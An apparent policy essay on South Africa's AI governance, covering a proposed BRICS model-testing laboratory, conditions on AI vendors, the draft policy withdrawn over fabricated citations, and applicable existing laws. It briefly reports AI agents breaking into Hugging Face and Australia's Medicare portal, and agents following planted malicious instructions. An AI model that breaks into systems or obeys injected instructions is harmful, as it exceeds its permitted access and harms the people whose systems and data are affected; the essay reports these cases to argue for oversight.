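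Brazil already has a better arrangement with Argentina for nuclear inspections. In 1991 the two countries, which had both pursued secretive nuclear programmes, set up a joint agency in which each country's inspectors check the other's sites. A BRICS laboratory could similarly keep Chinese staff from grading Chinese models. Open weights add a protection that nuclear inspectors lack. If the laboratory publishes its methods, a university in Nairobi or Toronto can download the same model and repeat most of the test, so outsiders would probably soon discover a false all-clear.

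Institutes in rich countries already test Chinese models, so a BRICS evaluation could duplicate their work. In 2025 the US government's testing centre reported that agents running on a DeepSeek model were, on average, 12 times as likely as leading American ones to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. Beijing could dismiss this as a rival's verdict, and a health ministry in Addis Ababa would have some reason to wonder whether the test was fair. Findings from Brazilian and South African scientists would be much harder to dismiss, whether they supported the American result or showed that it was exaggerated.

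A laboratory needs less consensus than a declaration because a few members can start without the others. Three governments that want to test whether models can hack also have fewer reasons to disagree than eleven trying to define human control. The BRICS vaccine centre that Ramaphosa praised is a network of national centres, and evaluators could work the same way, with each country hosting a team and all of them sharing tests. Bennett School's *Moving Beyond Competition* (2026), based on 714 policy documents, argues that cooperation on specific subjects can make progress without comprehensive agreement on principles. Those documents come from the UN, the World Trade Organization, the OECD and NATO, not from BRICS, so they are limited evidence of how BRICS would behave.

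### Joint conditions for companies that sell to BRICS countries

The laboratory would not cover closed American models, which BRICS members could reach only as customers. Members could agree to bar companies from selling a highly capable model in their countries unless an accepted body has evaluated it and the company promises to report incidents. Drug companies submit data to regulators on similar terms.

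BRICS has a GDP of about $29 trillion by Jiang's figures, but much of that gives it little influence over OpenAI and Anthropic, which do not offer their services in China or Russia. The other members together produce a little over $9 trillion, about a third as much as the United States. Most of the influence would come from India, where OpenAI has a very large number of users, with less from Brazil, Indonesia and the Gulf states, and little from South Africa.

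A company that disliked the conditions could stay away. Meta and Apple held back AI features from the European Union in 2024, citing its rules, and the EU is a much richer market. Users in Johannesburg would lose the best models, while Chinese companies would gain customers. Donald Trump has also threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules hurt American companies. Some developing countries would also object for their own reasons. Nambaryn Enkhbayar, a former president of Mongolia, told the Shanghai conference in July that governance "is not about regulating at the very beginning", according to Chen. He thinks countries must first be able to seize the opportunities.

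Conditions that cost companies little to meet would address most of these concerns. A frontier company that already works with AISI could submit AISI's report, so the extra cost would be small compared with losing the Indian market. At India's AI summit in February, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic signed voluntary commitments to strengthen evaluation in under-represented languages and to publish statistics about how people use AI. A condition of sale would make such commitments mandatory.

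The UN does not license AI products, so joint conditions would duplicate little of its work. China could still cause difficulties if it insisted that all members accept a Chinese regulator's certificate for a Chinese model. The medicines system avoids this problem because SAHPRA chooses which foreign regulators to rely on, and nobody can force it to add one. Each member could likewise keep its own list of accepted AI evaluators, and South Africa could leave off any it did not trust.

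The full version would probably fail for lack of consensus. Eleven governments would have to pass compatible laws, because a ban on unevaluated models that held in Brazil but not in Egypt would only be a national law. Jiang finds that BRICS members differ in their legislation, their dependence on Western technology and their idea of what AI sovereignty means. They also lack a common understanding of the risks.

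Governments could do much of this through their own purchasing instead. A health ministry that buys a chatbot service can usually write its conditions into the contract without a new law. It could ask for a full evaluation report, tests in local languages, advance notice when the company changes the model, and a warning within days if an agent breaks into any system. India, Brazil and South Africa could use the same clause, and other members could adopt it later. The clause would cover only what governments buy, which excludes the chatbots teenagers use privately, but it would protect the hospitals and benefit offices where a failure could do the most harm. Ministries would need staff who can tell a good evaluation report from a bad one. People who had spent a year or two testing open-weight models for weaknesses in a shared laboratory would be well suited to the job.

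## Does South Africa's policy at home match its words abroad?

At home, South Africa requires very little of what Ramaphosa asked BRICS to adopt in New Delhi. It has no national AI policy, no institute that tests frontier models and no law written to make AI companies report dangerous incidents. In April 2026 the government published a draft policy that would have filled some of these gaps, but withdrew it 16 days later because some of the sources it cited did not exist. The government will not publish a replacement before March 2027.

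### Inequality came before danger

When Ramaphosa spoke about AI at the BRICS summit in Rio de Janeiro in July 2025, he worried mainly about inequality. At the end of a speech on payments, investment and trade, he said that present choices would determine whether AI worsened global inequality or became a tool for inclusive development. He agreed with his Brazilian host, President Lula, that AI should serve everyone and "not just a few billionaires". He also wanted better international governance and hoped the G20 would help provide it. He did not mention AI-made weapons or systems that escape human control, or call for AI models to be tested.

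South Africa held the G20 presidency that year and set up a task force with similar priorities on AI, data governance and sustainable development. The presidency wanted to advance Africa's aims through investment and partnerships, according to the UN Development Programme's *South Africa sets its ambitious G20 agenda for digital public infrastructure*. The task force discussed fair access to data, ethical uses of AI and ways to narrow the scientific gap between Africa and richer regions, according to Farmer's Weekly's *G20 Task Force Three*. It also planned a facility to help countries write AI strategies and laws, and South Africa itself would have benefited from that help a few months later.

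Risk came up too, mostly as a question of fairness. When the task force's ministers met in Cape Town in September 2025, South Africa's communications minister, Solly Malatsi, warned that AI without strong oversight could deepen inequality and amplify bias. The G20's *Chair's Statement* (2025) mentions benefits and risks, and calls for all nations to help shape the technology. The South Centre (2025), an organisation of developing countries, praised the task force for taking up their priorities and echoing the BRICS leaders' statement from Rio. Malatsi's deputy, Gungubele, had described a modest role for the task force, saying it would coordinate, track and advise but not centralise control.

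In November 2025, G20 leaders met in Johannesburg for the group's first summit in Africa. They welcomed the task force's work and reaffirmed the G20's existing AI principles, according to Digital Policy Alert's *G20 Leaders adopted Declaration in South Africa Summit*. One of the main results was the AI for Africa Initiative, as RegTech Africa's *Africa Takes Centre Stage in G20 Leaders’ Declaration on AI* reported. The initiative is a voluntary platform to help African countries get computing power, skilled people and data. The United States boycotted the summit, so the initiative started without the government that has the most influence over advanced chips.

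The investment half of Ramaphosa's New Delhi proposal therefore continues what South Africa had been asking for all along, while the half about testing models is new. Events since July 2025 probably explain much of the change. At that time, no AI agent had broken into Hugging Face, and the heads of the leading AI companies were not asking for a slowdown. Ramaphosa deserves credit for noticing these events, but because his position was new, his officials had little time to prepare anything at home.

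### What the withdrawn draft would have done

The government had proposed its own AI safety institute five months before the speech. The proposal appears in the Department of Communications and Digital Technologies' *Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026), published in Government Gazette 54477 on 10 April. The department planned seven new bodies.

- A National AI Commission, or Office, would coordinate policy across government.
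- An AI Ethics Board would deal with bias, privacy and fairness.
- An AI Regulatory Authority would audit AI systems and issue certificates.
- An AI Ombudsperson would help people challenge decisions that AI systems had made about them.
- An AI Insurance Superfund would compensate people whom AI had harmed, in cases where it was hard to say who was liable.
- A National AI Safety Institute would work with similar bodies abroad on the science of AI safety, and write guidelines.
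- A monitoring centre would use AI to track how efficiently public services were running.

This is a lot to set up for a government short of AI specialists. The department gave no costs and meant to secure the funding during the 2026/27 financial year. It modelled the superfund on the Road Accident Fund, which compensates car crash victims and has been insolvent for many years. Some duties also overlapped, since both the Regulatory Authority and a separate "independent oversight body" would certify AI systems. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) had reported in February that the government preferred to let existing regulators handle AI in their own sectors rather than create a single AI regulator, but the department's draft kept those regulators and added a new one.

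The department's rules on risk drew on the European Union's AI Act, which sorts AI systems by how much harm they could do. High-risk systems would include those that control water supplies or power grids or help decide who gets credit. Organisations would have to test such systems for bias, assess their effect on human rights and name somebody accountable for them. A bank that used AI to refuse a loan would have to tell the applicant so in plain language, and the applicant could contest the refusal. The department also listed options it had not settled on, including licences for high-risk applications.

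These rules concern what people use AI for, but many of the dangers that Ramaphosa listed in New Delhi depend more on what a model can do. Helping with homework is a low-risk use, even if the same model could also plan a cyberattack. The department addressed this problem in a few sentences in a chapter on research and innovation. It accepted that some highly capable models present "unpredictable risks" and need their own thresholds, but left those to later policy. It wrote nothing about AI helping to make biological weapons.

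The passages on human control are bolder but a little confused. The department wanted critical systems to have "built-in safety brakes" and to always remain under human control. But it also counted reinforcement learning with human feedback, the stage of training in which people rate a model's answers, as a kind of human oversight. That training can make the model safer on average, but it doesn't ensure that a person oversees the model when a hospital uses it. Frontier companies were also using the method long before the draft appeared, so requiring it would have changed little.

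Much of the draft was about growth. The department made education, health care and agriculture its priority sectors. Start-ups would get tax breaks, grants, credits for computing and access to "regulatory sandboxes", where they could test products under supervision with more flexible rules. Government departments could buy directly from small firms, including those led by women or young people, under exemptions from procurement law. The department also proposed building supercomputers and a national data centre, providing real-time translation between the country's 12 official languages, and making internet access a socio-economic right. It was undecided about how far to rely on foreign computing. It recommended partnerships with international cloud companies, but also included a "contrary view" that these would endanger sensitive data.

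Some people thought even this draft was too cautious. Stafford Masie, a technology investor, warned in an open letter that South Africa risked "regulating away" its part in the global AI economy by putting governance ahead of infrastructure. His criticism applies more to the seven unfunded bodies than to the rules, most of which would cover high-risk uses and not affect ordinary start-ups.

The department called the draft a "work-in-progress", which is fair for a text meant for public comment. But the draft was also late, since its own timetable called for the government to finalise the policy in the 2025/26 financial year, which ended ten days before the draft appeared.

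### How the false references got through

News24 discovered that several of the draft's academic sources did not exist, and Malatsi withdrew it on 26 April. According to SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026), he said the "most plausible explanation" was that somebody had included AI-generated citations without checking them. He also said the lapse proved the need for vigilant human oversight of AI, and promised consequences for the people responsible for drafting and quality control. The department then suspended two officials as a precaution while it investigated, according to Moonstone's *AI policy rewrite begins as department traces source of fake references*.

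ITWeb's *SA's draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026) put the number of invented references at up to six. DLA Piper (2026), another law firm, wrote that at least 10% of the academic references were fictitious. Both can be right, because 28 of the list's 67 numbered entries are submissions to the department from organisations and individuals, such as Microsoft and the City of Cape Town. Six false entries make up 9% of the whole list and about 15% of the other 39.

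Malatsi later said his side had given the department "very, very robust" feedback from the first draft onwards (Schutters, 2026, *Hallucination-free (hopefully)*). That feedback evidently did not cover the sources. The minister admitted, "We didn't interrogate the bibliography", which Whitehead (2026) used as the headline of *'We Didn't Interrogate the Bibliography'*.

The explanation is believable, because people who review a policy usually argue with its proposals and seldom look up the journal articles it cites. The mistake is also spreading beyond governments. The Next Web cites a study in Nature that found at least one possibly invented citation in 2.6% of academic papers published in 2025, up from 0.3% the year before. But the cabinet, which Ramaphosa chairs, also missed the problem when it approved the draft for publication, and Malatsi told Parliament in May that his department learned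 of the false references from News24's report. Journalists independent of the government took two weeks to find errors that several layers of officials and ministers had overlooked, which is a good argument for the kind of independent evaluation that Ramaphosa later proposed for AI.

### A slow and private redraft

Cabinet approved the withdrawal of the draft AI policy in early June. Khumbudzo Ntshavheni, a minister in Ramaphosa's office, said this would allow the policy to be reworked to set national standards on the ethical use of AI, according to SAnews' *Cabinet approves withdrawal of AI policy* (2026). The Department of Communications and Digital Technologies published the formal notice, *Withdrawal of the Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026), in the gazette on 12 June.

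South Africa's national science academy, ASSAf (2026), called the withdrawal an opportunity and asked for more scientific rigour and expert oversight in the next draft. Reuters' *South Africa targets January 2027 for revised AI policy after earlier withdrawal* (2026) reported that Malatsi had by then appointed an independent expert panel to review the policy. An official told MPs that the panel would not write the new text, according to ITWeb. This seems sensible if the experts are to judge the result, since they could hardly review their own text independently.

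The timetable has since slipped. In May the department planned to send the redraft to cabinet by November 2026 and invite public comment in January 2027. By late October the drafting team was working towards a 30 November deadline, with cabinet due to receive the policy by March 2027 and public comment to follow (van Rooyen, 2026, *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline*). The department does not appear to have announced whether the team met that deadline, and outsiders cannot easily check because the text is not published until cabinet approves it for comment (Whitehead, 2026, *South Africans Won’t See Redrafted AI Policy Before March 2027, Official Says*).

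MPs have learned little more than the public. In May they complained that the department had told them about its remedies but not what had gone wrong, ITWeb reported. In late November the officials rewriting the policy told Parliament's communications committee that they had no mandate to brief it (TechCentral, *Officials leave MPs in the dark on South Africa's AI policy*, 2026; Whitehead, *SA Officials Fail to Brief Parliament on AI Policy Redraft*, 2026). Governments often keep drafts from Parliament until cabinet has seen them. But Malisa-van der Walt (2026) argued in *Credibility is the real challenge facing South Africa’s AI policy* that the new draft must win back public trust, and secrecy is a poor way to do that after a mistake that outsiders had to find.

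Party politics may partly explain the bad temper. The committee's chair, Khusela Sangoni-Diko, belongs to Ramaphosa's African National Congress and used to be his spokesperson, while Malatsi belongs to the Democratic Alliance, a rival party in the same coalition government. Sangoni-Diko has also taken her own position on AI, arguing in July that countries should treat governance as a strategic advantage rather than a brake on innovation (Mzekandaba, 2026, *Parly chairperson touts ‘adaptive’ regulatory regime*).

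At the November meeting, the committee also considered a proposal for a dedicated AI Act. An Act could bind companies directly, whereas a policy mostly guides the government's own actions until Parliament or a regulator turns it into rules. In *South Africa's AI policy reset is a chance to build the rules*, published on 1 December, Whitehead (2026) made a related argument that the rules should be built in from the start rather than added later.

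South Africa's record suggests that an AI Act would not take full effect for many years. President Jacob Zuma signed the Protection of Personal Information Act (POPIA) in November 2013, but companies did not have to comply with most of it until July 2021. With a similar delay, an AI Act that became law in 2028 would take full effect in the mid-2030s.

### The laws that already apply

Companies that use AI in South Africa still face some rules in the meantime. DLA Piper lists POPIA, the Promotion of Access to Information Act and the Electronic Communications and Transactions Act among the existing laws that the draft policy would have helped implement. None of them is specifically about AI, but each covers some uses of it.

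Section 71 of POPIA gives people some protection by generally barring decisions with serious consequences for them that are based solely on an automated profile. For example, a bank generally may not reject a loan application just because of an AI system's profile of the customer. There are exceptions, but they come with conditions, such as giving the customer a chance to respond and enough information about the reasoning behind the decision. The word "solely" weakens the protection, because if a clerk glances at the screen and presses a button, the bank can argue that a human made the decision.

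The Electronic Communications and Transactions Act dates from 2002, but one of its rules suits AI agents well. It presumes that people who use an "electronic agent" to make a contract must honour it, even if they never reviewed what the agent did. A shop whose AI agent orders ten thousand chairs may therefore have to pay for them. The Consumer Protection Act treats software as goods and can make suppliers liable for harm from a defective product even if they were not careless. The Constitution protects equality and privacy and entitles people to fair decisions from the state, and a government department still has those duties when it hands a decision to a machine.

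These laws would be much less help if an AI agent broke into a South African hospital, as OpenAI's agent broke into Australia's Medicare portal. When an organisation has reason to believe that an outsider has obtained personal information in its care, POPIA requires it to notify the people affected and the Information Regulator, which enforces the Act. That duty would fall on the hospital, which might not have noticed the break-in. The AI company might know weeks earlier, but the duty would be hard to apply to a foreign company that was never responsible for the records. The Cybercrimes Act punishes people who break into computers intentionally, so it fits a criminal who uses AI as a tool much better than a company whose agent broke in without anyone asking it to.

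### The New Delhi proposal against the record at home

The table compares what Ramaphosa asked BRICS for with the April draft and with what South Africa has now.

| Ramaphosa's request to BRICS | Withdrawn draft, April 2026 | In place, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent evaluation of AI | A National AI Safety Institute, mainly for research and guidelines | No public institute for testing frontier models |
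| Meaningful human control | Human oversight of critical decisions, with "safety brakes" | Limited protection against fully automated decisions |
| Mandatory reporting of serious incidents | Reporting on the government's own use of AI | Reporting of personal-data breaches by whoever held the data |
| Stronger safeguards as capability increases | Stricter rules for riskier uses, but no thresholds for capable models | No AI-specific rule |
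| Investment in sovereign AI capacity | Supercomputers, data centres and grants, without a budget | An ageing national supercomputer and mostly private data centres |

The draft matches the New Delhi speech most closely on investment, though neither included any funding. They also agree in principle on human control. They match least on incident reporting and on safeguards that increase with a model's capability, the two items that would most directly affect frontier companies.

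South Africa has a reasonable excuse for some of the missing safeguards. To set a threshold, a regulator needs people who can measure what a model is capable of, and the country has very few of them. Incident reporting, however, requires little expertise. The communications department already runs a Cybersecurity Hub that takes reports of computer attacks, and the hub could take reports from AI companies too.

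### Is South Africa being hypocritical?

The draft policy drew harsh criticism. McCrindle, in *AI policy debacle shows dangers of technology used without public oversight*, praised Malatsi for withdrawing it quickly but argued that AI needs governing in the public interest, not by "opaque systems and corporate power". The Next Web mocked a policy that "could not survive a bibliography check". Both were writing about the draft, not Ramaphosa's diplomacy, but their criticism could easily be extended to his New Delhi speech. Other governments might ask why they should take advice on scientific evaluation from one that did not check its own references.

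A government can be careless with footnotes and still be right that outsiders should test powerful AI, so that jibe proves little. A better criticism is that Ramaphosa asked BRICS for mandatory incident reporting without first proposing it at home. The BRICS rule needs eleven governments to agree, while at home his own coalition governs. Other members might fairly wonder how much South Africa wants a rule it has not tried.

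A country with little capacity arguably has the most to gain from sharing an evaluation. Testing a model for a dangerous ability costs about the same whether the result protects one country or eleven. Britain can afford its own institute and would save only some money by sharing, whereas South Africa might otherwise have no test at all. On this view, South Africa is not being inconsistent when it asks BRICS for something it lacks. Ramaphosa was also fairly open about the weakness, since he asked for investment in capacity in the same passage.

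This reply works well for laboratories and computers, which are expensive and easy to share, but not for laws or the officials who enforce them. If BRICS evaluators warned Pretoria that a popular chatbot gave dangerous medical advice in isiZulu, it would be unclear which regulator should act. The Information Regulator deals with personal data, the telecoms regulator with networks and broadcasting, and the medicines regulator with products that their makers intend for medical use. A general-purpose chatbot does not fit neatly into any of these categories, so the warning could pass from one office to another while people went on using the chatbot.

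South Africa would therefore need to do some of the work itself even if BRICS accepted everything Ramaphosa proposed. The cabinet could name one office that receives warnings about AI and must pass them to the right regulator within a day or two, without waiting for the redraft or an Act. The office would cost a few salaries and would be just as useful for warnings from London or OpenAI.
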